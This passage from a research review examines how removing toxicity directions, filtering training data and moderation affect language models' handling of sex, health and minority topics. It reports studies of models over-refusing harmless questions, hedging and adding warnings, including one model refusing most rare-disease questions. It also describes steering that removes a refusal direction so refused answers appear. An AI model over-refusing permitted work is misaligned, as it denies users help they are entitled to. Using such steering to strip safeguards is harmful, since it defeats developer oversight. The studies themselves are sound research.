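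*From Directions to Cones* searched for a toxicity direction without success, which suggests a different difficulty. It used ToxiGen, whose toxic and harmless sentences are both about minority groups, so mentions of a group should largely cancel out of the difference between the two sets.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that removing the difference-of-means direction stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still wouldn't write anything toxic. Removing a direction found by another method produced gibberish. The researchers concluded that they had no valid toxicity direction. This may mean that a single direction captures less when the groups are balanced and the hostility is mostly implicit, and that directions found elsewhere owe much of their strength to explicit words. However, a chat model's refusal training interferes with this test, and Li and colleagues did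 steer Olmo after training probes on the same dataset.

### What a list of words can show

A list shows only the top few of tens of thousands of tokens, and for most of these models it covers only two of the directions removed. It also gives the words without context. "Vagina" next to "boobs" and "girlfriends" suggests pornography more than gynaecology, and a model may well have learned that direction from pornographic or abusive text. If so, a health question might hardly activate it.

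That is a good defence of methods that act only when a direction is active, but a weaker defence of plain subtraction. When Lee and colleagues subtract a vector from the last layer, each token's score falls in proportion to its dot product with that vector. A model like GPT-2 stores only one vector for each token, so the penalty on "vagina" would be much the same in a medical leaflet as in a pornographic story.

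The harm from lowering a word's score depends on what else the model could have written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subtracting a toxicity direction lowers the score of "vagina" by 1 relative to every other token, which divides its odds by 2.7. If almost no other word fits the sentence and the model had given "vagina" a probability of 99%, the probability falls only to 97%. If the model had given it 60% and the rest to vaguer words, it falls to 36%, and a vaguer word becomes more likely. The model would still use "vagina" when nothing else fitted, but its answers about pain or discharge would become less specific.

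The evidence from different models is also not fully independent. Lee, Yang, Li and their respective colleagues all derived their word lists from probes trained on Jigsaw's comments, and Uppaal and colleagues took their pairs from a set generated with the help of the GPT-2 probe. If Jigsaw's labels mix sex with hostility, the same mixture will appear across these models. Finding it repeatedly supports the idea that directions inherit what is in their labels, but is little evidence of what a direction learned from better labels would contain.

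Researchers could check this more directly, with little extra work, by publishing the probe's dot product with every token instead of only the top six words. Anyone could then look up where "vagina", "condom", "gay" and "Muslim" fall compared with words like "elbow" and "gardener".

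## Experiments that detoxify a model and measure what it loses

The words that a toxicity direction promotes suggest what a model might lose if researchers removed that direction. To measure the actual loss, they have to test the model on harmless text about sex, health or minorities before and after detoxification. Two teams ran such tests in 2021, one on GPT-2 medium and the other on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Both models are tiny by current standards, and neither was a chat assistant. The tests covered minority groups and African American English, but not sex or health.

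### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways, each using labels from Civil Comments. The first was fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The second was PPLM, which shifts the model's activations, in this case to make its text less toxic. Lee and colleagues later used PPLM to make text more toxic. The third was GeDi, in which a second, smaller language model adjusts the probability of each next token. The fourth was output filtering, which kept the least toxic of ten continuations. PPLM's results matter most here because it is the closest of the four to steering against a toxicity probe.

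The researchers first measured perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This means that, on average, the detoxified model gave the next token about 48% of the probability that GPT-2 had given it in white-aligned tweets, and about 23% in tweets that mentioned an identity.

The gap between dialects grew with the strength of detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Strong GeDi gives some tokens almost no probability, and perplexity rises sharply whenever a real tweet contains one of them, so the ratio doesn't mean that the model's own writing became hundreds of times worse. At GeDi's default strength,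 perplexity was nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

Some of the damage isn't specific to minorities. The methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets, so the researchers expected some loss on tweets of every kind. Comparing AAE with white-aligned tweets controls for this only if both differ equally from the comments, and AAE may well differ more. The identity-mention result calls for even more caution, because those tweets came from a separate search and may differ from the white-aligned ones in subject and style. But the tests may also have missed some damage, because the researchers dropped any tweet that Perspective API scored as toxic. That would have removed harmless tweets wrongly scored as toxic, which are probably the ones that detoxification affects most.

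Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to skewed labels, but they did not repeat the experiment with corrected ones. GPT-2 was already worse at African American English, so perhaps any disturbance to its activations would have reduced its performance most on that dialect. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

To judge the models' writing, the researchers gave them the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and had them add 30 tokens to each. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the workers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and every method except fine-tuning made the text less fluent. Quality was even lower on AAE prompts, where all the detoxified models tended to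 change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on white-aligned ones. With 50 prompts per dialect, these comparisons are rough, but they are the study's only evidence on output filtering, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

One published example happens to involve sex. The tweet's writer confronts a man for disrespecting a woman and mentions possibly being a virgin. GPT-2 continues both the AAE and white-aligned versions crudely. In the AAE version, the continuations from PPLM and output filtering both begin "in heaven", as if the writer had claimed to be the Virgin Mary. This may be entirely because the AAE tweet capitalizes "Virgin" and the white-aligned one doesn't.

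### Filtering the training data

For their data-filtering experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then trained three more models from scratch on versions of C4 filtered at Perspective scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The table gives the loss per token on unseen C4 documents and on Wikipedia articles.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic documents (below 0.1) | Loss on most toxic documents (0.5 or above) | Loss on Wikipedia |
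|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The mildest filter raised the loss on the most toxic documents by 0.54, more than half the 0.90 increase from the strictest filter, while raising it by only 0.03 on the least toxic ones. With the strictest filter, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

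All three thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 range that the researchers consider advisable for content moderation. Jigsaw had aimed its bias corrections at the higher scores. A harmless page about gay people that scored 0.15 would pass a moderation filter set at 0.7 or higher, but the two stricter filters here would remove it.

The researchers compared the filtered and unfiltered models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. Filtering raised loss for every group, but more for women than for men, and more for minorities than for European Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about women and men equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Among the ethnic groups, its loss was lowest for Hispanic Americans, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, yet filtering raised loss most for Hispanic Americans. This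 suggests that the larger increases weren't simply due to the model already being weaker on those groups.

On tweets, the filters widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on African American English (AAE) and 4.77 on white-aligned English, and filtering raised it more on AAE. All of this damage comes from missing training data, so it is weaker evidence about steering than the PPLM results are.

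The researchers also had the models continue sentences from the web and looked at the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of these outputs from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest filter, so the filtered model could still write the word. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model wrote fewer toxic outputs overall, so harmless ones that the classifier overrates could make up more of those scoring above 0.5. The increase therefore doesn't mean that filtering made the model more hostile to gay people. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

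After strong detoxification, most outputs with toxicity scores above 0.75 were false positives. The published examples include a description of a beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for music lessons, which scored 0.95. Pushing a model's score lower after this point may do more harm than good.

Human raters in the same study agreed that detoxification made the models less toxic. With the strictest filter, the average human toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 on white-aligned prompts, so AAE speakers would have seen less abuse too. Raters noticed almost no drop in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehensibility went from 0.98 to 0.97 and consistency with the prompt from 0.92 to 0.90, while grammar stayed at 0.98. But the quality ratings came from web prompts on many subjects, so a loss confined to one subject would barely affect them.

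The human toxicity ratings are also weak evidence about whether detoxified models lose talk of sexual health. Welbl and colleagues report that their instructions to raters left it unclear whether sexually explicit content, such as an educational article on sexual health, counted as toxic. If some raters marked such text as toxic, a model that stopped producing it would have received better ratings from them.

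### How a small loss can hide a large bias

The larger losses on some groups are evidence of harm, but a small rise in loss is not evidence of safety. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filters. Suppose a filter draws drafts from a model until it accepts one. It accepts a text $x$ with probability $c(x)$, which may depend on the subject but is never below some minimum $\varepsilon$. If the model alone writes $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the model and filter together produce it with probability

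$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average acceptance rate over all the model's drafts. Since $Z$ is at most 1 and $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, $p'(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, gives

$$\text{loss with filter} \le \text{loss without filter} + \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the rise is at most 0.046. A perplexity of 11.0 would become 11.5 at worst.

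For example, suppose a filter accepts only 1% of drafts that mention condoms and all drafts that don't. If 10% of a model's answers to a question about contraception used to mention condoms, only about 0.1% would after filtering. Yet on a 100-token answer that mentions them, the loss would rise by just 0.045 per token, because the filter's penalty applies once to the whole text and the loss averages it over every token. Anyone checking the loss would conclude that the filter had done almost nothing, even though users would almost never see the word.

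Choosing the least toxic of four drafts raised the loss by no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for each of the six groups the researchers tested. A badly biased classifier could have produced increases just as small, so these results don't establish that the classifier was even-handed.

Filtering the training data can hide bias in the same way. If a new model learned to imitate the filtered system perfectly, it would have the same small rise in loss and the same tendency to avoid mentioning condoms. The proof doesn't cover steering, which can change the probability of every token, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution about it. Detecting this kind of damage requires counting how often a model mentions such topics as well as measuring how well it predicts text.

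### What a banned-word list removes

Even the unfiltered model in that experiment was trained on filtered text, because the creators of C4 had removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step to see what it had removed. The list was originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex", so a page of advice on contraception would be removed if it used that word once. Of the methods here, this word filter removes text on sexual health most directly, without using a classifier or a toxicity direction.

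The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Of the identity words they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample of these pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

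The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier assigned to AAE, compared with 6.2% of those it assigned to white-aligned English. Counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) also imply a disparity: the list cut the number of AAE documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%.

Those percentages probably include a lot of text that isn't AAE. When Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample, they found features of the dialect in at most 45% of the documents at any level of the classifier's confidence. At the highest level, the figure was 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of musicians. The speakers' ratings also suggest that the list removed many inappropriate or stereotyping texts, as its users intended, although the raters agreed very little about which texts those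 were.

Newer filters have not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English (AAE) than white-aligned English. Some of these filters identify a page's language or estimate its quality rather than detect toxicity.

The amount of text removed varies widely with the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages that mention people with Wikipedia entries. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective API removed only about 0.1% for every group. Filters that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or other favoured sources removed 11% to 45%, with a larger share removed for men than for women. A toxicity filter at an ordinary threshold may therefore matter much less than a crude word list or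 a quality filter. It is hard to tell which of these affected today's assistants, because most of the recent technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

The disparity is larger for transgender people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters and three moderation models on sentences from the web. C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three moderation models, including Llama Guard, also flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged them less often, at 3.5% compared with 5.7% for cisgender people, because it contained no terms for transgender people.

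The researchers calculated the high percentages on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not typical of the web. The sample also seems odd in places. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, which is hard to explain unless many came from similar pages, perhaps pornographic spam. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read, but that figure is probably higher than it would be for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and moderation models disagreed.

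These audits show that filtering removes harmless pages about health and sexual orientation, but none involved training a model on the remaining text. Only the experiment by Welbl and colleagues links the removal of pages to a model's performance.

### Side effects of steering in newer models

Researchers have recently begun to measure the side effects of steering chat models, but mostly with directions for properties other than toxicity. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered toxicity as well as topic, sentiment and readability. They tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on summarizing chats, news articles and scientific papers. Each steering vector was the difference of means over 100 pairs of texts written to differ mainly in the target property.

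The models almost never wrote anything toxic, so detoxification could change little. The smallest Llama model had an average toxicity score of 0.00 on news summaries before any steering, so subtracting the toxicity vector couldn't lower it. Adding the vector produced toxic text only at a strength of about 2 or more, where the summaries often degenerated into repeated toxic words. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality dropped substantially at strengths above 1, much sooner than with the sentiment vector. Larger models lost less quality.

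The one side effect on another property appeared in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where adding toxicity made summaries more negative. Steering sentiment did not change toxicity. If subtracting toxicity has the opposite effect to adding it, a detoxified model might summarize a news report about a rape in more positive terms. Braun and colleagues didn't break their results down by subject, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

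Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects much more widely, with five steering methods, three main models and 18 datasets. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias, but not toxicity itself. Their closest target was "explicit bias", which they measured by whether a model agreed with toxic statements from ToxiGen about minority groups. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, perhaps because the models already did well.

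The measure of side effects was the typical change in a model's scores on everything that had not been steered. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percentage points. Scores for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, moved by more than 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 points in the other models. A developer who checked only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes. None of the 18 datasets tests whether a model still answers questions about sexual health.

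Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled those that needed it. This limited side effects when they steered refusal. When they steered bias, it switched on when it shouldn't have, because the bias prompts looked so much like the ordinary instructions used for calibration. Harmless questions about minorities might likewise trigger a check meant to detect hostility towards them.

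Ong and colleagues didn't measure toxicity either. The closest behaviours they measured were how strictly a model refuses borderline requests and how actively it looks for harmful intent. But one of their results is relevant to the vague answer in the opening case. Steering towards one behaviour tended to make a model either more expansive or more terse in general, and this single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects they found. A toxicity vector could therefore shorten an answer about vaginal pain simply because it shortens every answer. A test would need to include comparable questions about, say, knee pain to show that the subject matters.

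Ong and colleagues also developed a way to forecast side effects without steering the model. They record activations from ordinary, unsteered text at the layer where the steering would happen and at a later layer, then fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. For a steering direction $v$ and a probe $r$ that detects some other behaviour at the later layer, the forecast is

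$$r \cdot (W v).$$

A positive result means steering should increase the behaviour, and a negative one means it should reduce it. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method is worse at predicting the size of an effect. Still, one could use it with a probe for whether an answer names body parts plainly, to screen a toxicity direction with little compute before running the full experiment.

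Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes a toxicity direction from a current chat model and compares its answers about sexual health or minority identities before and after. The closest result from a recent model is the altered news story in which a groping became a theft, and it comes from a single prompt. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), researchers detoxified a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B, and used a set of prompts to check whether it still knew about toxic concepts. A model could pass that check by explaining what an insult means and still give evasive answers about discharge.

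Researchers in the field know about this gap. *One Vector or Many?* (October 2026) steered two models away from toxic language. It cites Welbl and colleagues (2021) to warn that detoxification can make a model worse at harmless text by and about marginalized groups, but adds that "we did not measure this for our maps".

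## What chat models refuse and what their users report

Researchers outside OpenAI can't look inside ChatGPT, but they can ask it about sex, illness or being gay and record the reply. These tests cover the products people use, but researchers can rarely tell from a reply what caused it, as with the vague answer in the opening case.

### Refusing, hedging and filtering

An assistant refuses when it writes that it won't help. It hedges when it answers but keeps to generalities, adds warnings or refers the user to a professional. Filtering happens when a separate system blocks the request or the finished answer, and the user gets a stock message or nothing. Filtering and refusal can look the same to the user. Hedging is the easiest to miss, because many refusal counts treat a hedged reply as an answer. In the opening case, such a count would include the teenager the model turned away, but not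 the woman who got two vague sentences about looking after herself.

Two early tests, XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025), measure over-refusal. They suit questions such as how to kill a Python process, where the model either helps or doesn't. A model could have a low refusal rate on these tests and still answer questions about vaginal pain less fully than questions about knee pain.

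### Survey questions about minorities

The highest refusal rate on a minority subject is 42%, for LGBTQ+ questions in a test that used opinion surveys. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as acceptance of LGBTQ+ people, domestic violence and religious tolerance. The models refused LGBTQ+ questions more often than questions on any other subject. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the time on the sensitive questions, compared with 12.4% on harmless ones such as how important family is in your life.

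Refusing here is quite different from refusing to help a gay teenager, because the questions asked for a position on a scale, often in the role of someone of a given nationality. The researchers counted any reply without a position as a refusal, including "As an AI..." replies, which probably explains why the models refused an eighth of the harmless questions. In many of these countries, an accurate answer to a question about accepting gay people would probably express disapproval. By refusing, a model may therefore avoid stating a hostile opinion, which is roughly what its developers wanted. The 42% figure also comes from few questions, because the 29 sensitive ones are spread across seven subjects.

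Olmo 3 32B, an open model, refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, 18.6% after direct preference optimization (DPO), and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose slightly at first and then stayed level, so the extra refusals don't seem to come from lost knowledge.

To find out what a model would have answered, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the first token of each refusal. They took the probabilities that the model had given to the valid answers at that point and calculated the average answer $\hat{y}$ that these implied. They then scored it against the survey average $y$ for the country:

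$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 4, an implied answer of 3.1 scores 0.9 if the survey average is 3.4. The hidden answers to sensitive questions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that refusal blocks better answers than the ones users see. But the difference is less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale, and it disappeared when they used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. It is safer to conclude that the hidden answers were about as good as the open ones.

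GPT-5 was barely more likely to refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones, and it was also the most accurate model on the sensitive ones. Developers can evidently train an assistant without making it much more likely to refuse sensitive questions.

### Requests for abuse and erotica

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how refusals vary with the group a request mentions. They wrote 800 templates asking for harmful text, such as an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold significant roles in technology firms. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups and gave the resulting 32,800 requests to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

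Among genders, the models on average refused most often to write abuse about transgender men and women, and least often about men and women. Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. The models refused more often for Jewish people than for Taoists, and more often for Mexicans than for Americans, Canadians or French people. Among sexual orientations, all the models were most willing to write abuse about heterosexual people.

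All of these requests should have been refused, so a high refusal rate means better protection for a group, not the loss of harmless talk about it. Still, the requests differed only in the group's name, and that changed whether the models refused. If "transgender" also makes a model more likely to refuse a borderline but harmless request, transgender users will lose some useful answers. The experiment can't show whether this happens, but putting the same 41 names into 800 harmless templates would test it.

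In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) asked four models to play a girlfriend called Amy. The 20 requests ranged from watching a sunset together to mildly suggestive scenes to graphic sex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20. GPT-4o wrote the sunset scene and became more reserved as the requests became more explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote romantic and suggestive scenes but refused the five most graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and its replies sometimes included both a promise to keep things respectful and a description of undressing.

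Only the responses to the mildest requests show how models treat harmless content. Claude's refusal of the sunset scene looks excessive if the standard is sexual explicitness, although a company might reasonably not want its assistant to play a user's girlfriend. Lai also asked eight educational questions, including one about safe sex and consent, but the scores cover only the role-play, so a model that refused every scene might still explain how to use a condom.

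### Health questions

Most recent models hardly ever refuse ordinary health questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counted refusals in 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. No model refused a question in English. Nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, where the rates were 1.5% and 2%, so English-language tests may understate refusals for some users.

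*HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined to answer and gave no useful information, so a hedged answer would not count. The questions covered medicine in general, so the refusal rates don't show how the models handled the few that may have concerned sex.

In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, twice each. The questions were frank, such as how to tell whether a sore or bump on the genitals is an infection, and what a herpes outbreak looks like when it starts. Others concerned men who have sex with men, transgender people, and teenagers who want a test without their parents knowing.

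Two specialist doctors rated the 180 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The three models' median ratings ranged from 4.75 to 5 for completeness and were all 5 for safety. The doctors didn't rate refusal separately, but a refusal or a vague reply would have scored badly for completeness. One or two poor answers out of 30 might not show in the median, but a general reluctance to discuss genitals would.

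The test conditions probably favoured the models, because Zhang and colleagues wrote clear, grammatical questions and told each model to act as "a helpful medical information assistant". A frightened person typing slang into an app might get a worse answer. The doctors rated GPT-5.4 lower than the other two models for avoiding stigmatizing language, and its text had a median reading level of about 16 years of schooling, which could make even a complete answer hard to use.

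When users ask about mental health, chat models may talk about identity too much. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.3 50 real questions from a counselling site, about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups. They asked each question as written, with a statement that the person was straight, and with a statement that the person was, for example, gay or transgender. They asked each version three times, and none of the 450 answers was a refusal.

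ChatGPT mentioned the person's identity for 39 of the 50 questions in the LGBTQ+ version, but only two in the straight version. The researchers judged the emphasis unnecessary in nine of the LGBTQ+ cases. A gay man who asked why he no longer laughed was told about the social pressures on gay men. Another, who was depressed because of chronic pain, was told, "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man." The researchers counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three answers, which raises these figures somewhat.

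Some of the difference may come from a reasonable inference. People seldom mention that they are gay before asking about something else unless they think it matters, and a human counsellor might also assume that it does. But one case resembles the vague answer in the opening example. When a lesbian mother asked how to help her severely depressed daughter, all three of ChatGPT's replies comforted the mother and offered practical strategies only if she asked. ChatGPT didn't do this when the question left out her sexuality. This happened for one question in 50, so it could be chance.

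### Warnings instead of refusals

*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries, and 200 similar books with no record of such a challenge. Sexual content was the main complaint about 40% of the challenged books, and LGBTQ+ themes about 25%. The researchers sent each model 17 differently worded requests for each book and collected 40,800 replies. The models refused only 30 requests (0.07%), 27 of which concerned challenged books.

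The models did write more cautiously about the challenged books, which a count of refusals would not show. On average, 44.6% of replies about these books contained cautionary language such as "mature content", compared with 33.3% for the other books. Conditional phrases such as "it depends on" were also about three percentage points more common in replies about the challenged books.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the request.

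| Request | Extra warnings for challenged books, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Explain why people have challenged or restricted the book | 19.0 |
| Say whether a 14-year-old should read it | 13.5 |
| Recommend the book or not | 5.8 |
| Describe its main themes | 3.9 |
| Summarize the plot | 2.7 |
| List its most controversial or explicit scenes | −1.5 |

The largest figure is nearly meaningless as a measure of caution. Yu and colleagues counted warnings by searching for words such as "explicit". A correct account of why parents objected to a sexual novel will often contain that word, while the model has no objections to report for a book that nobody has challenged. It is also hard to fault the models for the second figure, since a parent who asks whether a teenager should read a book presumably wants to know what is in it. The differences are small for the plain requests at the bottom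 of the table.

The models mentioned sex in 87.5% of replies about the challenged books and 44.5% of replies about the others, although the two sets of replies were almost equally long. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others contain sexual content, so the models mention it more often than it occurs. The search may have inflated the percentages of replies by counting those that said a book had no sexual content.

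These averages combine very different books. A warning about *Fifty Shades of Grey* is fair, but the same warning about *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book in which two male penguins raise a chick, would label a gay family as adult material. Comparing warnings for books that have gay characters but no sex with warnings for similar books about straight couples would show whether gay characters alone draw more warnings.

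### Why the results differ

Four of these studies tested GPT-4o, so we can compare how roughly the same model treated different requests. It refused many requests to demean a group and redirected explicit role-play, but it refused none of the 400 medical questions in English and only one of 6,800 questions about books. The type of request therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. Models often refused requests for abuse, erotica or an opinion on a divisive subject, but rarely refused requests for information or advice.

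Some of the conflicting results come from differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused even the sunset scene, which GPT-4o and Gemini wrote. Models in the survey test also varied in how much more often they refused sensitive subjects than harmless ones, from almost no difference for GPT-5 to 37.6 percentage points for ALLaM 7B, an Arabic model.

A model's release date is a poor predictor of how often it refuses. GPT-5.4 refused medical questions slightly less often than the older GPT-4o, but one of the newest models refuses far more often than its predecessors.

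### Health refusals with another cause

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, refused a large share of the questions in six medical tests.

| Test | Questions about | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
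| PubMedQA | Summaries of medical research | 20.0% |
| MedQA | The American medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medicine | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist medicine with clinical images | 8.0% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text test. The refused questions weren't especially difficult. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly.

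The refusals clustered around basic biology. If a toxicity direction were responsible, we would expect them to cluster around sex, genitals and insults. In MedQA, 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. From these figures, we calculate that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the rest.

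In RareBench, the refusals were most consistent for inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, in which the body can't break down part of the protein in food. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection dominated by these disorders, but only 48.8% of those from a collection with many autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes these rates to its original prompt, but they presumably come from a second run with plainer wording, because the corresponding refusals add up to exactly the 1,011 reported for that run. The pattern wasn't perfect, since Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the other.

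The form of the refusals suggests a filter. In RareBench, the developer interface returned a refusal code and no text, whereas a model that had learned to decline would normally write a sentence or two. In the MedXpertQA text test, 39 of the 305 blocked replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, as if something had stopped the model partway through its answer.

Anthropic describes a classifier for biology and chemistry meant to catch information useful for making weapons, such as how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. A classifier like that might well react to enzymes and metabolism, though Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't confirm from outside that it caused the refusals. Anthropic also says the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers when the classifier blocks a request, but the researchers found no sign of this in any of 1,945 refusals.

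If Fable 5 had refused to answer the woman with vaginal pain, she might have thought it was avoiding talk of her body, when a biological term had triggered the refusal. Other written rules could have the same effect. For example, an assistant that filtered its answers with Llama Guard 3 might withhold her answer because it contained medical advice.

A model can also learn to refuse separately from learning to avoid toxic language. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by finding a refusal direction in a model's activations and steering along it. As they steered more strongly, refusals rose steadily from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer its probabilities had already implied.

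They also took pairs of prompts that asked the same question and differed only in the country named. The model answered one prompt in each pair and refused the other. Copying activations from the answered prompt into the refused one reversed the decision in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying from the refused prompt into the answered one reversed it in only seven. This experiment covered eight questions in one model, and it does not show whether the refusal direction overlaps with a toxicity direction.

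The team's search for a more specific cause gave a weaker result. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features, and found a feature in Tulu 3 8B that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions and none of the harmless ones. Switching it off changed the model's implied answers on average, but in the expected direction for only 16 of the 30 autoencoders they trained. The equivalent features in Olmo and Llama had no reliable effect.

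In Lai's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have refused more because of a rule about role-play than because of sexual words. It gave much the same reply to a request to plan a date as to the graphic requests, saying that it couldn't take part in "romantic or sexually suggestive scenarios". A toxicity direction should have activated much more strongly on the graphic requests.

Most of the requests about books contained little beyond the title and author, so a simple reaction to words in the request doesn't explain the warnings either. The models must have relied on what they had learned about each book, and training data full of news about book challenges would be enough to make them more cautious.

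These findings don't rule out a contribution from detoxification. The studies mostly measured refusals, and a toxicity direction would be more likely to make an answer vaguer than to produce a formal refusal. For the same reason, a refusal alone is poor evidence that a toxicity direction is involved.

### What users say

Users could notice vague answers that a count of refusals would miss. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on mental health, relationships, and gender and sexual health. The survey had multiple-choice questions about 15 situations and space for people to explain their answers.

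Sixty percent of the LGBTQ+ participants felt positive about using chatbots and 20% felt negative. Many valued being able to talk privately without being judged. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area expected better information from a chatbot than from the people around her. A transgender man used a chatbot for an overview of how testosterone would change his body, because websites disagreed. Others couldn't afford a therapist or hadn't yet told anyone about their sexuality.

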